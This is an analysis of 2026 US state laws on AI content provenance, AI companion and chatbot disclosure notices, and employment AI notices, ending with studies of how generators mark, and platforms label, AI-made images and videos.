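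Other differences look deliberate. In Washington, using a commonly supported standard such as C2PA is "considered compliant" with the duty to make provenance data hard to remove. Connecticut's law has no such provision, and it also requires providers to make the data difficult to "disassociate" from the content, a word that Washington's law does not contain. If Connecticut's drafters did work from Washington's text, they saw the guarantee and left it out. That makes it harder for a company to argue that C2PA alone will always satisfy Connecticut's law.

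Washington also requires government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if this is obvious. Private companies have no such duty under HB 1170.

### Utah's law and its drafting problems

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), passed as House Bill 276, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Part of it deals with fake intimate images. The rest is closer to California's model than Connecticut's law is, because it covers AI companies, online platforms and makers of cameras and phones.

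An AI company with more than one million monthly visitors or users must put a hidden marker in images, audio and video that its system creates or substantially modifies. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the marker must convey the time and date, and either "the name of the capture device manufacturer" or a digital signature that can prove whether an AI system created or substantially altered the content. The first option makes no sense for a picture that no camera took, and legislators seem to have copied the words from the section on cameras. Signing files is therefore the safer choice, and a C2PA record would do this.

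A bigger problem is that Utah defines a "user" as a Utah resident, and the state has only about 3.5 million people. Read literally, the platform rules apply only to a service that more than two million Utahns use each month, which is over half the population. A few very large services may reach that number, but many well-known platforms would not. The threshold for AI companies is less restrictive because it counts "visitors or users", and the law does not specify where visitors must live.

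I would not expect Utah's legislators to have intended this result, but

 a platform could still rely on the definition as written.

Where the platform rules apply, a platform must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users that the data is available and let them inspect it. The platform cannot knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible. Makers of cameras and phones produced for sale in Utah from January 1, 2028 must add a hidden marker to what the devices record, though they may let owners turn the marker off.

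Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces all of this, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The law doesn't require a visible label or a checking tool.

### New York's unsigned bill

Pluribus News' *New laws require labels on AI-generated content* (2026) listed Connecticut, Utah and Washington in June as the three states that had passed such laws that year, so similar bills in Arizona and New Jersey had not yet become law. The headline is a little misleading because none of the three laws requires a visible label.

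New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Stop Deepfakes Act. O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) reports votes of 60–1 in the Senate and 141–0 in the Assembly. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) says Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill. By early December there was no report that she had signed or vetoed it.

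The New York State Senate's *Stop Deepfakes Act* (2025) sets no minimum size for AI companies or platforms. Companies would have to record that AI created or edited the content, who made the system, when this information was added and, where feasible, which parts of the content are synthetic. The last item would be useful for a real photo in which AI has replaced one face. The bill covers only systems created or modified after it takes effect, so an old generator that nobody updates could keep producing unmarked pictures.

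Platforms would have to keep the data and show it to viewers clearly and conspicuously. The sponsor's summary, Sen. Andrew Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (2026), mentions only the duty to keep it. The duty to show it is more ambitious, since viewers would learn about the picture without looking for a button or a link. Penalties could reach $25,000 per violation, five times California's figure.

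The evidence on whether Hochul will sign the Stop Deepfakes Act is mixed. In January, her own budget proposal included a similar idea, tags on AI content that big platforms would have to preserve (Bloomberg Government, *Hochul Pushes Tags on AI Content, No Political Deepfakes in NY*, 2026). But on November 20 she vetoed a different AI bill, also passed almost unanimously, that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. She called it "inflexible" and thought it might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). The Stop Deepfakes Act is also broad and has no exception for art, although data inside a file intrudes on an artist's work much less than a warning does. If she signs it on the last day of the year, it will take effect in late June 2027.

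Since June 9, 2026, New York has required advertisers to conspicuously disclose any AI-generated person who appears in place of an actor (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only for translation, and ads for films or games that themselves feature synthetic performers. The duty falls on the advertiser, not the image generator, so a company that uses an AI-generated person to sell shoes must disclose it even if the image file contains provenance data.

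### The four laws in force or about to start

| | Connecticut | California | Utah | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makers covered | Over 1 million users a month | Any size | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Over 1 million monthly users |
| Media | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Images, audio, video |
| Hidden marker | Data showing whether the maker's system created or materially altered the content | Maker, system and version, time, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | Time and date, plus a signature that can prove AI use | Much the same as Connecticut |
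| Visible label | No | No, since September 30 | No | No |
| Free checking tool | Not expressly | Yes | No | Not expressly |
| Duty on large platforms | No | Yes, from January 1, 2027 | Yes | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, city attorneys, county counsel | Division of Consumer Protection | Attorney General |
| Penalty | Remedies under CUTPA | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Up to $2,500 per violation | Remedies under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
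| Start for AI makers | October 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026, revised September 30 | January 1, 2027 | February 1, 2027 |

### One picture from one generator

Suppose a company runs an image generator with three million monthly users across the United States. In February 2027, a user in Hartford asks it for a picture of a ferry on fire in Long Island Sound and downloads the result.

Connecticut's rule applies because the generator is over the threshold and available to the state's residents. California's law also applies, because people in California can use the generator. It requires the company to mark "any" image the system creates, with no exception for images made outside California. The company might dispute California's power over an image made in Hartford, but sorting users by state would be more trouble than marking every image.

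Washington's rule adds almost nothing for a company that already complies with Connecticut's. In Utah the company may have only 50,000 users, but it should assume that its three million visitors put it over the threshold.

One file can satisfy all four states. The company would attach a signed C2PA record with its name, the system's name and version, the time, an identifier and a statement that the system created the picture. It would also add a watermark that leads back to a stored copy of the record, and link to a free checking tool in the generator. The signature meets Utah's requirement, and using the C2PA standard meets Washington's. The watermark would help the company answer Connecticut's Attorney General if asked about screenshots.

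The result is different for a small company, such as one whose app has 800,000 users and makes birthday cards with another company's image model. Connecticut probably requires neither company to mark the cards, because of its user threshold and its business-to-business exception. California has neither of these, so the app's maker must keep the markers working, either as a covered provider or as a licensee. If it marks every card instead of only those made in California, someone in New Haven could receive a marked card because of California's law.

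### Where a product built for California might fall short in Connecticut

A generator that complies with California's law will nearly always comply with Connecticut's. California requires more detail in the marker and a free tool, which removes the doubt about whether Connecticut residents can read the data. California's standard of effort is also tougher, because a company must do what is technically feasible, while Connecticut requires only what is commercially and technically reasonable.

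The laws differ most clearly on assistive technology. A voice app for people who can no longer speak, with 1.5 million users, would be exempt in California until 2029. Connecticut has no such exemption, so the app's maker must already include provenance data in the speech it generates, as far as is reasonable, even if it leaves the data out in California.

California and Connecticut may also treat minor edits differently. Suppose an AI tool removes the "background noise" from a recording of a quarrel, and the noise is a second person shouting a warning. Noise removal is on California's list, so California requires no marker. Connecticut probably requires provenance data for an edit that changes the meaning this much. The safest course is to record every AI edit and describe it precisely.

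A smaller risk arises because California lets companies limit their checking tools. If a company used only a private watermark and opened its tool to a narrow group because it feared attackers, an ordinary Connecticut consumer might have no way to assess the picture. Including a public C2PA record alongside the watermark would avoid this.

A product built only for Connecticut would be much harder to adapt for California. It could lack the version number, the identifier and the tool, and its maker might have no process for dealing with licensees. Each of these gaps would violate California's law.

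### What happens after the picture is posted

The user in Hartford now posts the ferry picture, without mentioning AI, on a social platform with 40 million monthly users. People in several states see it, and some think a real ferry is burning.

California's duties for large platforms, which CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarizes, have applied since January. A viewer in Sacramento should therefore be able to find out on the platform that AI made the picture.

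A viewer in Hartford has no such right, because Connecticut's Act puts no duty on the platform. This is the largest gap in Connecticut's law, because most people will see a picture like this in a feed, and few will download it and look for a site to check it. Viewers in Seattle also lack this right. In Utah, the right depends on whether more than two million Utahns use the platform.

In practice, Connecticut residents may still get some of California's protection. A platform that processes each upload once and sends the same copy to everyone would have to keep the data for all viewers in order to keep it for Californians. The platform could decide separately where to show the notice. Showing it nationwide would be simpler and would avoid guessing where people are, but the platform could limit it to California if it thought that labels drove people away.

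Even California's rule does little if somebody posts a screenshot of the ferry image instead of the original file, because only the watermark is likely to survive. SB 1000 now defines provenance data as information in a format that complies or works with widely adopted specifications. A private watermark probably doesn't meet that definition, so the platform would not have to look for it.

### Connecticut's working group

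The Connecticut General Assembly chose to study the question for platforms. Section 18 of the Act assigns the proposal for a signal on AI content to a working group, as one part of one item on a list of ten. The group must also advise on small businesses, trade secrets, a possible technology court, state agencies' use of AI and several other subjects, all by February 1, 2027.

The Act provides for 16 voting members. At least six must come from the AI industry, businesses that use AI or their trade associations, and two more must represent small businesses. Two seats go to labor organizations, two to academics and two to members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. No seat is reserved for a social media company, a news organization or a consumer group, although these groups have the most direct interest in the signal. The Attorney General or a designee takes part without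 a vote.

The leaders of the legislature's consumer protection committee, General Law, chair the group together with the academy's director, also without votes. Maroney, who wrote the Act, co-chairs that committee, so he is in a good position to turn a proposal into a bill. The Act required the group to hold its first meeting by August 31, 2026.

The group will have to decide what should trigger the signal. California ties its rule to data already in the file, so a platform only has to read that data. Section 18 refers to synthetic digital content, which includes anything that AI produces or manipulates, marked or not. If a law required a signal for all of it, platforms would have to guess about unmarked files and would sometimes put an AI label on a real photograph. Text would be even harder, because section 18 includes it but Connecticut's provenance rule does not, so most AI-written posts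 would contain nothing for a platform to read.

A rule modeled on California's would be easier to write and to obey, and the largest platforms will have built the necessary software by the time the group reports. Unmarked fakes would still go unlabeled, but the viewer in Hartford would learn that the ferry was AI-generated. The report is due about a month into the 2027 legislative session, which leaves time to pass a bill that year if the group agrees on one.

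## From October 2026 to October 2027: Connecticut's notices to people who deal with AI

Connecticut's notices go directly to people who deal with AI, whereas the provenance rule puts data in a file, where most people will never look. The notices go first to people who pay for a large AI generator, then to people who talk to a convincing AI companion, and later to workers and job applicants.

### October 2026: the terms of an AI subscription

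Section 1 of the Act would have covered even a recipe app with 200 subscribers. Its replacement, section 46 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), covers only generators with more than one million monthly users. The two versions require similar content in the notice but differ on who must send it, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) calls them "substantially similar". Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) still describes the repealed section, so a small company relying on it might send notices that Connecticut doesn't require.

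The notice must contain enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy or keep the subscription. Public Act 26-100 added examples of the limits a company must disclose: those on images, transcription and tokens (the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use). For example, if a plan slows down after 500 images a month, the company must state this in the notice.

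A company has to disclose its discretion to cut off or weaken features but doesn't have to limit that discretion, so it could write "we may reduce any feature at any time." That sentence alone might not satisfy the rule, because a consumer who read it would still know very little about what the plan provides.

A click on a button marked "I accept these limits" would probably count as the consumer's written acceptance. The company needs this acceptance for renewals too, and Inside Privacy notes that the rule doesn't seem limited to subscriptions that renew automatically. Read literally, the rule requires a new written acceptance every month for a monthly plan, even if nothing has changed. A company could reasonably argue that the first acceptance still covers unchanged terms, since a renewal notice only has to list what is new or different. But if the company cuts the allowance from 500 images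 to 300, it needs the customer's written agreement before the next charge, and an email that treats silence as consent would not be enough.

People who subscribed before October 2026 may never receive a full list of the limits that already applied, because their next notice will be a renewal notice.

Section 46 repeats the provenance rule's loosely worded definition of generative AI, so it may be unclear whether the company behind a text-only chatbot must send a notice. The mention of tokens suggests that legislators had chatbots in mind. But the question affects few large companies, because most popular chatbots also make images or speak.

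The rule does not protect people who buy a subscription for work. A freelance designer would probably not be entitled to the notice if she subscribed to make posters for clients, but would be if she subscribed to make them for a child's birthday party. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each willful violation, according to Inside Privacy.

### January 2027: what counts as an AI companion

Public Act 26-100 did not change the companion rules, which are in sections 4 to 6 of the Act. The hardest part of the definition to apply is that a companion must be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". This requirement depends on what the product can do, regardless of what the company built it for. The Connecticut General Assembly did not define "relationship". An AI that remembers a user's job and last argument with a sister can plausibly sustain one, while an AI that forgets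 everything when the user closes the window probably can't, however friendly it sounds.

The companion rules have no minimum number of users, so a student who runs a companion app for 50 people is an operator. The rules protect anyone who uses a companion for personal purposes "within the state", including a visitor from Boston but apparently not a Hartford resident on vacation in Maine.

Section 4 then lists seven exclusions.

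| Excluded | Conditions | Example that would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Business chatbots, such as those for customer service, internal research, education or financial services | Used only for such purposes and not marketed to consumers as a companion | A bank's chatbot that the bank advertises as "a friend who is always there" |
| Video game chatbots | Limited to replies about the game, and unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics | A game character that will discuss the player's divorce |
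| Stand-alone smart speakers | Act as voice assistants, don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to create emotional attachment | A speaker that asks every evening how its lonely owner is feeling |
| School tools | Designed solely for specific curriculum goals, with no open-ended companionship | A math tutor that also chats about the weekend |
| Health care support systems | Don't present themselves as human, have no human-like features and aren't designed to meet social or emotional needs | A condition-management coach with a face and a personality |
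| Narrow, task-specific tools | Cover a discrete topic or function, and their primary function is not to discuss mental health | An app that only talks users through anxiety |
| Companies that supply AI models to others | Excluded to the extent that they don't solely decide how users will encounter the model | A model's maker that also runs its own companion app |

A product is exempt if it meets any one exclusion, which weakens the stricter ones. For example, a medication reminder called Rosie, with a smiling face, fails the health care exclusion because it has human-like features. Its maker could still argue that it meets the exclusion for narrow, task-specific tools, which has no rule about faces or names. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that other states have similar exclusions, but that Connecticut's appears narrower because of its condition about mental health.

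The exclusion for smart speakers has almost no effect, because it covers only speakers that don't sustain a relationship, and a speaker that can't sustain one wouldn't count as a companion even without the exclusion.

The last exclusion is oddly placed, because it excludes companies from a definition of a product. It also applies to anyone who provides an AI system to "another individual or entity", and a user is an individual. A company whose app lets users design their own companion could therefore argue that the exclusion covers it, because it doesn't "solely" decide how they use the app. A court would probably reject this argument, since the exclusion treats the "end users" as different people from those who receive the system, and accepting it would exempt many of the most popular kinds of companion app.

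### When the operator must give a notice

The notice is required only if the companion *would* make a reasonable user believe that it is human. Morrison Foerster's summary uses "could" instead, which would require a notice in more cases. WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut’s New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) omits the condition, as if every companion needed a notice.

The test concerns someone who uses the companion, not a stranger shown a few lines of the conversation. A user may have seen the app's name, advertisements and sign-up page, which could make it clear that the companion is AI. But if a user meets the same companion through an unexplained text message from "Jess", a reasonable person could easily believe that Jess is human.

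A permanent written notice has to stay visible for the whole interaction, so a line at the top of the chat that scrolls out of view would not qualify. A written label would also not qualify during a voice call if the phone's screen is off, so a voice companion will often need spoken notices.

An operator who is unsure whether a reasonable person would be fooled without a notice can display a permanent label. The label provides the notice if the law requires one, and it takes up little space on the screen.

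### A seven-hour conversation

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old in Connecticut each talk to a convincing AI companion from 7 p.m. until 2 a.m. without a break. The operator has chosen repeated notices instead of a permanent label.

Both users must get a notice at 7 p.m. if this is their first conversation in 24 hours. After that, the Act requires a notice "at least once during each three-hour-period" for the adult and at least once an hour for the 15-year-old. It leaves unclear whether the opening notice also counts for the first period.

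| | Adult | 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| If the opening notice counts | Two notices: at 7 p.m., and once between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. | Seven: at 7 p.m., and once in each hour after 8 p.m. |
| If it does not count | Three: at 7 p.m., once more by 10 p.m., and once between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. | Eight: at 7 p.m., and once more in each of the seven hours |
| A schedule that works either way | 7:00, 9:55 and 12:50 | 7:00, 7:55, 8:50, 9:45, 10:40, 11:35, 12:30 and 1:25 |

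The table lists no separate notice for the adult's last hour, from 1 a.m. to 2 a.m., on the assumption that an incomplete three-hour period doesn't require one.

The better reading is that the opening notice does not count as the notice for the first three-hour period. The Act joins the two requirements with "and", which suggests that the operator must meet each one separately. If the opening notice counted, the adult could get one notice at 7 p.m. and the next at 12:59 a.m., a gap of almost six hours under a rule with a three-hour interval. Law firms have also assumed that the requirements are separate. WilmerHale describes the repeated notices as coming on top of the opening one ("plus"), and Morrison Foerster writes that they come "thereafter", a word that section 5 does not contain. The operator still has a decent argument that the opening notice counts, because a notice at 7 p.m. is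 literally given during the period from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. The repeated notices would still have a purpose on this reading, since they would cover a second conversation later the same day, when no opening notice is due.

Breaks make a bigger difference than the opening notice, because the repeated notices apply only to "continuous" interaction and the Act doesn't specify how long a pause must be to end it. If a teenager chats all evening in 50-minute stretches with ten-minute breaks, an operator that restarts its timer after every pause might show only the opening notice. If the adult comes back at 8 a.m. and chats for two hours, no notice may be due, because less than 24 hours have passed since the first conversation began and the new one is shorter than three hours.

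The operator also has to know which schedule to use. The protections for minors in section 6 apply only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, but the hourly notice in section 5 depends on the user's actual age. If the 15-year-old signs up as a 21-year-old and gets notices every three hours, the operator has broken the hourly rule as written, even if it had no reason to doubt the stated age. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the hourly interval could become the default if operators choose to treat all users alike. A permanent label would also avoid this problem, without interrupting anyone.

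### The ban on claiming to be human

Even an operator whose companion is too obviously artificial to need a notice must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. WilmerHale slightly overstates this duty when it describes operators as "responsible for preventing" such claims. One false answer in a million conversations would not by itself show that an operator's measures were unreasonable. An operator that had never tested how its companion responds to "Are you real?" would have a much weaker defense.

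The companion also must not contradict any disclosure that it isn't human. If the screen shows "AI companion" and the companion mentions growing up in New Haven, it contradicts the label, even though it hasn't directly claimed to be a person. This part of the ban applies only if there is a disclosure, so an operator that adds a voluntary label must also keep the companion from contradicting it.

The Act has no exception for role-play. Suppose a user asks a companion to play a Victorian detective, then asks the detective whether he is a man or a machine. The ban expressly covers answers to this question, and a lonely user may be asking sincerely, though "A man, of course" is arguably a claim by the character and not by the companion. The safest design is for the companion to step out of the role briefly and answer truthfully.

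### Four products

In addition to the notice and the ban, operators of companion products must have a protocol for detecting signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, refer users to help, and publish the protocol on their websites.

| Product | Is it a companion? | Is a notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's support chatbot | No, if the bank uses it only for support and doesn't market it as a companion | No |
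| A general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations | Probably, but uncertain | Usually not, because users know it is AI |
| A character in a video game | No, if it can discuss only the game; otherwise uncertain | Rarely |
| A romance app | Yes | Uncertain if the app is sold as AI; yes if users would think they had met a person |

The bank's chatbot is the easiest case because the first exclusion allows it to remember the customer, use a human name and sound sympathetic without counting as a companion.

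It is harder to say whether the companion rules cover general-purpose assistants, which fit none of the exclusions well because people use them for everything from tax questions to advice about a marriage. The Act's test is only whether an assistant is able to sustain a relationship, and many people already talk to these assistants about their lives every day. A maker could still argue that remembering that someone is vegetarian is not a relationship. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* warns that the companion rules may force significant redesigns of many language models on the market, not only companion bots.

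According to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, the law firm DLA Piper thought in May that the law might in effect ban general-purpose chatbots for Connecticut residents under 18, because it is difficult to make a language model reliably avoid everything the law prohibits for minors. This probably overstates the problem, since section 6 requires measures that meet or exceed industry standards, not a model that never fails. The article is wrong that adults must get hourly notices.

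For most general-purpose assistants, the uncertainty matters little for the notice, because a reasonable person who opens a well-known AI app knows it is AI. A lifelike voice that calls users on the phone, however, might need a notice. The uncertainty matters more for the ban on claiming to be human and for the rules on minors, which apply to any companion.

Whether the exclusion covers a game character depends on the word "cannot". A blacksmith in a fantasy game may be designed to discuss only swords and quests, but if a language model writes his lines, a determined player can often get him to talk about something else. Under a strict reading, a single long conversation about the player's depression would show that the exclusion doesn't apply. A court might apply the exclusion to a character that reliably changes the subject. Few players would think the blacksmith was human, although they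 might in an online game where people control some of the characters.

The romance app is plainly a companion, but it may not need a notice, because someone who downloads an app called "My AI Girlfriend" knows that the girlfriend is AI. The products most likely to create strong attachments could therefore be among those that never need a reminder. The test is what a reasonable user would believe, even if an attached user might come to half-believe that someone is really there. But a dating site that mixed AI profiles with those of real members would clearly need a notice for each AI profile that could fool its users.

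### The statement for minors who use mental health companions

Section 6 requires operators to take measures to stop their AI companions from offering mental health services to users the operators know, or should suspect, are minors. Companions designed to provide those services are exempt if they meet certain conditions, including a clear and conspicuous statement that the companion "is not a licensed mental health professional".

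The companion must display this statement at the beginning of every interaction, not just the first in 24 hours, so a 15-year-old who opens a counseling app three times in one evening should see it three times. The companion does not have to show it to adults. The statement is required even if the app is obviously artificial, because a teenager could still get the impression that it has professional credentials.

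Displaying the statement is not enough to let a companion counsel minors. Its developers must also follow clinical best practices and make clear who is accountable for any harm, and its operator cannot market it as a substitute for a licensed professional.

### Companion notices in other states

Several states have passed AI companion laws, which differ in how often operators must remind users that they are talking to AI. The other states' intervals in this table come from Morrison Foerster's comparison.

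| State | Adults | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Every three hours, or a permanent label | Every hour, or a permanent label |
| Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Georgia | Every three hours | Every hour |
| New York | At the start, then every three hours | Same as adults |
| California | At the start only | Every three hours |
| Oregon | At the start only | Every three hours |

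New York requires the notice for all users, while Connecticut requires it only if a reasonable person would think the companion was human. An adult who spends an evening with "My AI Girlfriend" should get reminders every three hours in New York and may get none in Connecticut. Morrison Foerster places Connecticut toward the stricter end of this group, which is fair if only the intervals between reminders matter.

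Under *SB 243*, California's law on companion chatbots, the operator must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human, a condition much like Connecticut's. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this even when the chatbot is obviously AI, and must remind the user at least every three hours. PPC Land reported that SB 243 set no frequency for notices during a conversation, which is wrong for known minors. If a companion chatbot seems human, a 15-year-old whose age the operator knows would get fewer reminders in California than in Connecticut.

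The states also differ in who can enforce these rules. Connecticut leaves enforcement of the companion notice to its Attorney General, as New York does, while California lets injured users sue.

California amended its companion law twice in September 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, as the more substantial amendment. It requires operators to assess risks to children, submit to independent child safety audits and set default limits on how long a child can chat. A 15-year-old's seven-hour conversation could exceed California's default limit, whereas Connecticut requires only that operators offer minors and their parents tools to manage screen time.

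These chatbot rules start in July 2027, according to *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (Maxwell, 2026). SB 1119 also amends the section of California's business code that contains the companion notices, section 22602 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Operators should check the amended section before they build a product around the three-hour interval.

### California's 2027 rule for large businesses' chatbots

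California will also regulate the kind of chatbot that Connecticut's first exclusion leaves out. Assembly Bill 1609 became law on September 28, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Connecticut's companion rules. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*).

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609* (2026) describes the April version of the bill. A large business could not present its customer service chatbot as human, and had to disclose that it was AI if a reasonable person would think it was human. The business also had to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human agent within 15 minutes of a request. Public prosecutors could enforce the bill. Maxwell's December summary of the final law also includes an AI disclosure and a clear way to reach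 a human.

For example, if a large bank's chatbot, Maya, wrote messages that would lead a reasonable customer to think a member of staff was typing, the bank would have to tell a customer in Sacramento that Maya is AI, but the Act wouldn't require it to tell a customer in New Haven. The Act's ban on claiming to be human wouldn't cover Maya either, although a direct lie to a customer could still violate Connecticut's general law on deceptive business practices.

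California's revenue threshold leaves out most small shops, so AB 1609 is much narrower than the requirement legislators there considered in 2025, which would have applied to every bot. But it covers the companies whose support lines most people use, and it goes beyond labeling by giving customers a person to talk to when the chatbot doesn't help.

### October 2027: workers and job applicants

Section 9 of Connecticut's Act requires a notice only if the technology both interacts with people and influences a decision such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to text applicants about night shifts and heavy lifting, score their answers and send only the best third to a manager. The warehouse must tell applicants that they are interacting with an automated tool of this kind. If the system only scheduled interviews, the warehouse would probably not have to give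 the notice, because the system would not meaningfully affect who got the job.

The exception for obvious cases applies only if it is obvious that the person is interacting with "automated employment-related decision technology". If the warehouse renamed Sam "HireBot" and gave it a robot icon, applicants would know they were texting a machine. They might still think it was only collecting their details for a manager to read, and not realize that its score could end their application. The warehouse would be safer with a message like "You are texting with an automated system that helps decide who gets an interview."

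Unlike section 10, section 9 doesn't require a written notice or set a time for it. But it requires employers to tell people that they *are* interacting with the technology, so a notice given after the conversation ends would be hard to defend. The simplest solution is to put the notice in Sam's first message.

Sam's developer can take over the notices under both sections through a binding contract that clearly identifies the duties. This would suit a small employer that buys Sam as a finished product and can't edit its messages. Without such a contract, a developer that sells its technology for employment decisions must give the employer the information needed to write the notices.

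Section 9 applies to an employer who "deploys" the technology on or after October 1, 2027, and to deploy means "to put [it] into use". It is unclear whether this covers a system already in use before that date. A warehouse that started using Sam in September 2027 could argue that it deployed Sam before the starting date and never has to give the notice, even to someone who applies in 2030. The Attorney General could reply that the warehouse puts Sam into use again each time it advertises a job. An employer that rushed to install a system in September would be taking a legal risk just to avoid giving a one-sentence notice.

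## What studies show about labels, provenance data and chatbot notices

Connecticut's provenance rule can help viewers only if the company behind an AI generator marks its output and the mark is still readable when the picture reaches them. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the makers of the most popular generators now usually mark their output. Social media platforms often lose or ignore the mark, and the Act puts no duty on them.

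### How many generators add marks

The latest test took place on September 21, 2026, ten days before the Connecticut rule took effect. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten popular AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then checked the files for marks showing that AI had made them. Of the 17 files, 15 had a machine-readable mark. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

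Some marks were much stronger than others. Eleven files had a C2PA record that a public checking site could verify. In the other four, from Meta, Kling AI and HappyHorse, the researchers found only an ordinary metadata tag, which probably would not satisfy Connecticut's rule. Only four files had Google's SynthID watermark, although others may have had private watermarks that outsiders can't read.

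Less popular tools did much worse in an earlier survey. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 image generators found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nineteen (38%) added a machine-readable mark, though five of those marked only some of their images. Nine put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes for a fee.

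Whether a generator added marks depended less on the company's size than on whether the company had built its own model. Eight of the 10 generators from companies that had built their own model added marks, compared with three of the 15 that rebranded another company's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish popular image models, supply code that adds a watermark, but the researchers couldn't find that watermark in many of the apps built on those models. Connecticut's rule has a similar gap, because it probably doesn't cover small apps built on licensed models.

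The 2025 survey's count is probably out of date. The survey came before the California, EU and Connecticut rules took effect, and the EU gave generators already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. The survey could also have missed private watermarks, because the researchers had detectors for only a few kinds.

Viewers also need a way to read the marks. In August 2026, the human rights organization WITNESS and Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, looked at 13 AI companies with more than one million users a month. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool of their own. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every test image from the company's own generator.

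### What platforms do with the marks

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and their co-authors then posted their 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had put an AI label on 36 of the 59 posts (61%). Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

A user could not have guessed which files would go unlabeled. All four platforms labeled everything from Google's Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube failed to label OpenAI's files, which had valid C2PA records. YouTube also failed to label a video from Grok, the AI tool of X's owner.

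IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, offers a good explanation for similar gaps in an earlier test, from March 2026. Meta's AI tool wrote its mark in ordinary photo metadata, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently didn't look there. Instagram did, but apparently didn't read C2PA records. Pinterest checked both places, but its software could read only the simpler type of C2PA record, which OpenAI used, and not the type Google used. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the mark in both ordinary metadata and C2PA records. This would take them little effort, and Connecticut's Act allows it because the Act doesn't prescribe a format.

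The March test was Indicator's second audit of the platforms. Its reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67%, and Instagram did worst, labeling 15 of 105. In the first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on the same five platforms, which correctly labeled only 169 of them.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a smaller test from the same month. Reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it on eight platforms, none of which kept the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything, but viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure, and it did not mention AI.

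| Test | What the testers posted | How much the platforms labeled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 posts on four platforms | 61% |

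These numbers don't form a clear trend because the testers used different tools and platforms, but some of the improvement is real. Every platform except Instagram labeled a larger share in Indicator's second audit than in its first. Instagram's result was so much better in September than in March that Meta has probably changed what its software reads. However, the September test used one new account on one day, so using a few different files could have changed the percentages a lot.

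A platform's label also doesn't usually stay with a picture when someone downloads it. When the researchers downloaded their own posts in September, most of the original marks were gone, and only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded copy. A clip saved from Instagram and posted on X may therefore have no mark that X can detect.

The surviving marks were the ones that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could detect. This evidence covers only a handful of files, but Connecticut's Attorney General could use it against a company that adds only metadata and argues that a watermark would make no difference.

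*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots and recompression also remove metadata. The way a user saves a file can matter too. A reporter for the technology news site The Decoder found that the download button on Sora's website kept a video's C2PA record, but right-clicking on the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. That test came before Connecticut's rule took effect. A provider would have trouble defending the same result now, since it controls its own website.

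### Labels on the fakes that people actually see

Test uploads are the easy case, because the researchers weren't trying to hide anything. For a more realistic picture, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms in late August 2026 for words such as "war", "storm", "police" and "deepfake", collected 10,722 public posts, and examined 500 of them by hand.

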